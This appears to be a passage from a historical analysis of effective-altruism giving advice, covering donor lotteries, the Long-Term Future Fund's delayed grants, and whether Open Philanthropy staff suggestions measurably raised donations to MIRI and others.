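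The argument assumes that a large gift does at least as much good per dollar as a small one. A charity with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a one-in-ten chance of $100,000, so its supporters should give to it directly. Shulman recommended using lotteries to reach sums between $50,000 and $500,000. With that much, a donor can pay for a new post or invite proposals, and it is worth charities' time to answer the donor's questions. He thought that donors with far larger pools would tend to miss small opportunities and local knowledge.

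Dewey's suggestion that a winner fund academic research on AI safety depended on the same economy of scale. But a winner who asked him which projects to extend would rely on the judgement of someone who already chose AI grants for Open Philanthropy.

### What the winners did

Christiano first offered to guarantee a pool of $100,000 from his own donor-advised fund. Eighteen people, including Cotra and Toner, contributed $45,650, and he reduced the pool to that amount so that he carried no risk. On 15 January 2017 a public random-number service run by a US government agency produced the winning number. It belonged to Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050 for an 11 per cent chance. He had entered before Open Philanthropy published its 2016 list, so Beckstead's advice there cannot have persuaded him to enter.

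Telleen-Lawton took over three years to spend the money. He gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, a volunteer group that he thought would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to hire paid staff. In 2020 he gave the remaining $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, which was trying to help governments respond to COVID-19. He would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew if he had only had his original $5,000 or so, but with the larger sum he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money.

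But he acknowledged that the delay might have been a significant drawback, and that careless investment had lost the pool at least $5,000 in returns. For a long time he also doubted that he could find good projects that Open Philanthropy and similar funders had not already covered. The lottery gave him a reason to search, but he found both projects through people he knew. He met the Czech group while teaching at workshops it hosted, and a colleague told him about Epidemic Forecasting.

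Sam Deere opened the next round in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017), six days before Open Philanthropy published its 2017 list. Shulman and Christiano had asked CEA to run it. Deere's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) lists Adam Gleave as the winner of the 2017 round's $100,000. Gleave made grants to ALLFED, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop.

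ALLFED and Wild-Animal Suffering Research had both been on Open Philanthropy's 2017 list. Gleave may have used the list, or he and Open Philanthropy's staff may only have known the same small set of organisations. He does not mention the list in the abstract of *2017 donor lottery report* (2018), where he explains that he wrote mainly for other donors because several of his grantees still had substantial funding gaps. By publishing his reasons, Gleave let people who had never entered the lottery benefit from his research. He did not take up Dewey's suggestion of funding university projects.

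No donor won one of the 2018–19 lotteries, because the winning number fell in the share held by the guarantor who had topped up the pool. The winner of another described, in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, starting with organisations that Open Philanthropy had left partly unfunded because it did not want to provide too much of their income. Staff had given that concern as one of the main reasons for inviting individual donors to contribute. The winner largely agreed with Open Philanthropy's views and looked first for places where they differed.

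Donor lotteries continued after the five lists ended. One drawn in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million. According to a February 2025 update to *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2024), an anonymous donor won the right to allocate $200,000.

### The Long-Term Future Fund under Beckstead

The fund made its first grant in March 2017, to BERI. BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, had asked Beckstead for $50,000, but the fund held only $14,838. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) records that Beckstead gave all of it and that the rest came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund. Beckstead knew Critch, liked the idea and saw himself as a natural first funder for new ventures. He did little to check whether someone else would have funded it.

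That was the kind of grant a busy foundation might miss, but the fund then made no others for more than a year. In early 2018 Henry Stanley complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was holding $348,167, or 95 per cent of what donors had given. The money was in cash and earned nothing. Stanley noted that organisations in the movement valued money a year from now at 12 per cent less than money today. The fund had not published a schedule either, so donors could not tell whether giving directly would be better.

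Beckstead replied in April that he was a few months behind a schedule he had not made public. He planned to pay out about once a year, mostly to organisations he knew and had supported before. He did not have time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects, and feared that weak ones would represent important ideas badly or keep better projects from taking their place. Donors could still read on the fund's web page that its manager had a record of backing newer organisations and would probably continue to do so.

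By July the balance was about $1 million, partly because of gifts of cryptocurrency, and another critic urged people to stop donating until the management changed. Beckstead answered that he had just recommended grants that would use up the money. He said he had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy could fund most of the ones he wanted, and he had concentrated on its larger budget. He agreed that a suitable manager with more time would probably be better. This weakened Dewey's argument for the fund, which was that its manager would have the time to choose carefully.

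EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists the grants that emptied the fund on 15 August:

| Recipient | From the Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $174,021 |
| CEA | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 |

These come to $917,002, of which MIRI received just over half. Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff size, with extra for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in this fund than in his other one. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's existing writeups for his opinions of the organisations. He suggested that the organisations spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics, because their work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be". He left out university groups, including FHI, because university rules would make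 such spending difficult. CEA's money was for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities.

MIRI (2018) announced its grant alongside a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which supports Beckstead's view that MIRI was no longer short of money. Childcare and laptops may well have been good value, but dividing money by headcount among familiar organisations takes little research, and research was supposed to justify pooling the money. Donors had also funded CFAR, which they could not have predicted from the lists because it never appeared on them.

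A new team took over that autumn. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), it gave $95,500 to four grantees after a very short application process, and held back some of the roughly $120,000 available because it had not had time to evaluate other promising applications. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports that the team distributed $875,150 in a later round, including $150,000 to CFAR, only $50,000 to MIRI (under 6 per cent of the total), and $50,000 to Ought, which Open Philanthropy's committee suggested that December. The team also funded individuals with small projects, the sort of applicant Beckstead had lacked the time to vet. Gleave later joined the fund's managers.

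### The case against delegating

In 2016 Dewey had asked donors to make their own judgements, because he wanted a diverse funding culture. A year later the first item on his list was a fund run by a colleague. Open Philanthropy staff managed three of the four EA Funds, so a donor who delegated to one of those three gave more money to people who already helped direct a much larger budget. The recipient got that money without another funder's judgement being added. Open Philanthropy would presumably have counted a gift to MIRI through the Long-Term Future Fund as outside money when it calculated its own share of MIRI's funding.

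Bollard and Amanda Hungerford admitted a version of this problem when they suggested the EA Animal Welfare Fund in Open Philanthropy's 2018 list. They warned that the fund might cement "groupthink within the movement" and said donors with independent views might prefer to give elsewhere. In the fund's favour, its four managers worked close to full-time in the field and had supported 38 projects across 20 countries. That is a good answer to the objection, because the managers could find groups in Bangladesh or Indonesia that a small donor would never hear of. The Long-Term Future Fund had no comparable record in 2018.

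A lottery reduces diversity less than a fund does, because a randomly chosen donor decides where the money goes, rather than a foundation's employee. Over many draws, each donor's views get the weight their money would have had anyway, but in a single draw one donor decides for everyone. In the comments on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, a reader accepted that a winner would think longer but suspected that one person's allocation might still be worse than many separate ones. Others worried that Gleave's careful report would lead people to expect winners to justify themselves as institutions do. Winners might then avoid gifts based on intuition or private knowledge, which institutions find hardest to make.

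A donor who thinks Open Philanthropy chooses better than they can doesn't need a fund or a lottery. They could give to one of Open Philanthropy's grantees and ask Open Philanthropy to reduce its own grant by the same amount. The purpose of the gift would then be to displace the foundation's money, which is the usual objection to giving alongside a foundation.

Luke Muehlhauser's entry in the 2018 list described delegating only part of his giving. He gave some money to one or more EA Funds and some to the donor lottery. The rest went on small, one-off gifts that he thought would do more good than Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant it expected to make. He chose cases where explaining the background to another funder would take more time than the sum was worth. His example was a new laptop for a promising person he knew well, who was short of savings while changing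 careers and had an unexpected financial setback. Winnings from a lottery run through a donor-advised fund could not have paid for it, because such funds give only to registered charities.

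## What is known about the effect on donations

The lists raised an organisation's income only if readers gave it money they would otherwise have kept or given elsewhere. The best evidence would be reports from donors that they had done this, with the amounts. Karnofsky asked for such reports once, in Open Philanthropy's 2015 list, when he invited anyone who gave because of the recommendations to let staff know. The request does not appear in the 2016 list.

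Neither Open Philanthropy nor GiveWell appears to have published a total for donations prompted by the suggestions. The most likely place for one was GiveWell's metrics report for 2015, which covered the first five weeks after the list came out because, according to GiveWell's blog, its figures ran to 31 January 2016. The report lists 20 grants that Good Ventures made through Open Philanthropy, worth $6.4 million, but no gifts from individuals to the suggested organisations. GiveWell left Open Philanthropy's work out of its metrics for 2016, and Karnofsky described the main goal for that year as making more grants.

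GiveWell traced its influence by surveying donors and asking charities about gifts they had received directly. From the survey, it learned how 36 per cent of the 14,287 people who gave to its recommended charities in 2015 had heard of it. The Against Malaria Foundation had received $6.9 million from donors whose reasons were unknown. GiveWell had influenced about 80 per cent of the foundation's smaller gifts with a known source, so it applied that share to the $6.9 million. Together with a similar calculation for a second charity, this suggested that GiveWell had influenced $7 million to $10 million beyond the $110.1 million it had tracked.

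Much smaller organisations tracked the donations they influenced too. Animal Charity Evaluators, which Bollard suggested in 2016, expected to spend only about $300,000 that year. Its *2016 Giving Metrics Report* (2017) describes asking charities which gifts its advice had influenced, then checking their answers against donors' own reports to avoid counting gifts twice. The report estimated that these gifts came to about $3.6 million for 2016. Open Philanthropy could have done the same, but it recommended over $100 million in grants that year and had little reason to track $500 donations.

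### MIRI's fundraiser in 2016

MIRI published enough about its income to let readers compare the staff list with the flow of donations. It had usually held one fundraiser in summer and another in winter, but in 2016 it tried a single one in the autumn. MIRI (2016) set a basic target of $750,000 and expected about a fifth of its donations to arrive outside the campaign. Donations came in slowly until the last week, which nearly doubled the total, but MIRI still fell about $160,000 short. According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), another $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial hire over the next 18 months, from among those MIRI was putting off.

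| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2016 | MIRI opened the fundraiser |
| 31 October | The fundraiser ended with about $589,000 from 251 donors |
| 11 November | MIRI asked for the missing $160,000 |
| 13 December | MIRI was halfway there, and its newsletter cited Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin |
| 14 December | Open Philanthropy published its list, in which Dewey and Beckstead suggested MIRI |
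| 22 December | MIRI had closed the gap, and cited Dewey, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt and Hoskin as endorsements |
| 31 December | Gifts since the start of November had reached about $450,000 |

The timing suggests that the list may have increased donations. The second half of MIRI's funding gap closed within eight days of publication. If about $80,000 had arrived by 13 December, some $370,000 came in the rest of the month. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports about $430,000 for December, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when MIRI ran winter fundraisers. The review describes some of the donors as "possibly motivated by public posts" and names the same four people in a footnote, adding that 80,000 Hours had echoed them.

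But on 11 November, a month before the list came out, MIRI had predicted a late surge. Its best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting for the end of the year, which was sensible because it had just cancelled the winter fundraiser that many of them were used to. MIRI later took the donor records as a sign that existing supporters had held back, rather than that a group of new ones had turned up at the last moment.

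MIRI's donors also give late in the year when no staff list mentions MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 in direct donations, of which 71 per cent came on or after 25 December and $582,427 on the last day of the year. Coefficient Giving's list that December suggested METR but not MIRI.

Four people publicly endorsed MIRI in 2016, so even if endorsements did move some of the money, a donor who read all four might not have been able to say which one mattered. MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) shows that two were already public before the staff list. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had explained why he was donating to MIRI. Hoskin, an investment analyst who also writes as Larks and compares AI charities every year, had reviewed MIRI alongside similar organisations. Both were giving MIRI their own money, which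 may have impressed readers more than Dewey's suggestion, which came with strong reservations about the research. On the other hand, Dewey and Beckstead worked for the funder that had just declined to give MIRI more, so their support might have reassured a donor put off by that decision.

The list could have brought MIRI at most $370,000 in donations that December. The true figure is probably a small part of that, and might be close to zero.

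### Who used the lists

The clearest sign of the staff list's influence is its use by another adviser, 80,000 Hours. For *The effective altruism guide to donating this giving season* (2016), the charity read over 50,000 words that people in effective altruism had published that month on where to give, including the list. In most causes it picked the organisations that the most "authorities" supported. For AI it chose MIRI and linked to the arguments of Hoskin, Cotton-Barratt and Dewey.

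For biosecurity, criminal justice and nuclear weapons, the guide listed only suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff, and its two main choices for farm animals were Bollard's. It quoted Karnofsky's caveat that these were not outright recommendations, but a reader who went straight to the entry on nuclear security would have found one name and a donation link.

The 80,000 Hours guide makes the lists' effect on donations harder to count. Someone who gave to Cosecha, one of the criminal justice groups, after reading the guide would probably have credited 80,000 Hours, although Cockburn had chosen the group. The guide also makes support for MIRI look a little broader than it was. MIRI told supporters in its next newsletter that both Open Philanthropy's staff and 80,000 Hours had highlighted it as a good giving opportunity, but the two recommendations were not independent, because 80,000 Hours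 had read the staff list before choosing.

Donors' own accounts provide much less evidence. *Where Some People Donated in 2017* (Dickens 2018) summarises the choices of about 35 people, and none of the summaries mentions the December list as a reason. Several of these people gave to organisations on the list. Zach Groff chose Wild-Animal Suffering Research after being impressed by its staff and output. The blogger Zvi chose MIRI because of private information, personal experience and a paper on decision theory. One donor who had reviewed the work of several AI safety organisations gave large sums to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a smaller one to AI Impacts, though only MIRI was on the list.

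The closest examples of donors following the published suggestions come from two Open Philanthropy employees. Berger gave 10 per cent of his donations to farm animal groups that Bollard recommended, but he worked with Bollard and had little need of a blog post to learn his views. Mike Levine made small donations to some organisations in a different post of suggestions, about recent executive actions. Levine's case shows that a donor who had followed a published list might well mention it.

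The lack of any mention of the lists in donors' accounts is still weak evidence against an effect. Dickens paraphrased and may have left out minor influences. People who publish accounts of their giving also tend to enjoy working out where to give. The lists were more useful to donors with only an hour to decide at the end of December, who rarely write about their choices afterwards.

Other references to the lists are only links. *2016 Donations* (2016), a donor's blog post of 26 December, directed readers to Open Philanthropy's recommendations and grants "for other perspectives". The donor's two largest gifts went to CEA and 80,000 Hours, both of which Beckstead had suggested twelve days earlier. The list may not have influenced these gifts, because the donor credited their own thinking and conversations with people in effective altruism, and sat on the boards of some of the charities they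 supported.

Two reposts gave people a chance to see the suggestions, but neither records a gift. Giving Compass, a website for donors, published an extract from the 2018 list as a starting point for readers' own research. It singled out the International Refugee Assistance Project and the National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls. Gertler (2019) reposted the 2019 list on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Open Philanthropy Staff*, eight days after the original and with five days left in the year. A copy of that repost shows a score of 21 from readers' votes.

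### What small donors contributed to MIRI

MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant made up 22 per cent of that, and Blake Borgeson gave another 13 per cent. Excluding the grants from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, some 570 contributors gave about $1.7 million. A gift of $1,000 was about 0.04 per cent of the year's income.

MIRI's income more than doubled the following year. Its *2017 in review* (2018) gives a total of $5,849,500 from 745 contributors, with about 42 per cent of the money in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy again contributed a little over a fifth of the total. An anonymous donor, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Christian Calderon together gave more than $2.1 million in cryptocurrency. Most of the growth in individual giving did not come from the kind of donor Open Philanthropy's staff wrote for.

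Even if the staff list had doubled what donors of between $500 and $5,000 gave to MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2017, the change would be hard to see in MIRI's total. According to MIRI, 358 donors gave $2,504,625, and the 75 who gave amounts in that range contributed $113,556, or less than 5 per cent. Buterin's gift alone was worth almost seven times as much. Some donors also had a reason to give that was unrelated to the list. According to MIRI's *fundraising success* (2018), three professional poker players had promised to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations, and MIRI's supporters used up its $300,000 share of the match within two weeks.

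The number of donors to MIRI is a better measure than the total donated, because one large gift cannot distort it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 list included MIRI, but its 2018 list included no AI organisation. If many people had given to MIRI because of the list, some of them should have stopped giving in 2018.

| MIRI's fundraiser | Amount | Donors | Was MIRI on that December's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
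| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | Yes |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | No |
| 2025 | $1,802,437, before matching | About 350 | No |

The number of donors to MIRI's fundraiser fell by only ten from 2017 to 2018. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) links the smaller share of money from cryptocurrency holders to lower cryptocurrency prices. The comparison between the two years is crude. The 2017 list came out on 22 December, when much of that year's fundraiser was already over, and new matching schemes in 2018 may have brought in new donors who replaced any who had come through the list and left. A count of donors also would not show whether a few readers made larger gifts. Still, this is the closest thing to a test in the public figures, and it gives no sign that the lists brought MIRI dozens of donors.

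MIRI was also a good place to look for an effect, because its supporters read the blogs and forums where people discussed Open Philanthropy and it published its income in unusual detail. The Bronx Freedom Fund or Sinergia Animal might have gained proportionally more from a few readers who had never heard of them, but MIRI's figures cannot show whether they did.

Even a gift prompted by a list may have changed little. MIRI hired five research staff in 2017 but spent just under $2.1 million, slightly more than a third of what it raised that year, so a donation that December mostly added to its savings.

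### What became of the organisations

An organisation's survival is poor evidence that a $1,000 donation to it in 2016 did any good, because a few rich supporters can keep it going for years. MIRI has survived, but its strategy has changed significantly since 2019, and it now puts more effort into warning the public and governments about AI than into the mathematical research that Dewey doubted. After its 2025 fundraiser, it received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. Those two gifts came to about seven times what some 350 donors had given directly in December. MIRI's present work also does not show whether Dewey was right to think that its old research might be better than it looked.

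FHI closed in April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020, so a loss of donor interest does not fully explain the closure. The closure does not change the value of the work that donors paid for in 2016. The freeze matters more for people who gave after reading the December 2019 list, because their money may have arrived just before FHI lost much of its freedom to use it. Neither they nor Zabel's committee had an obvious way to foresee this.
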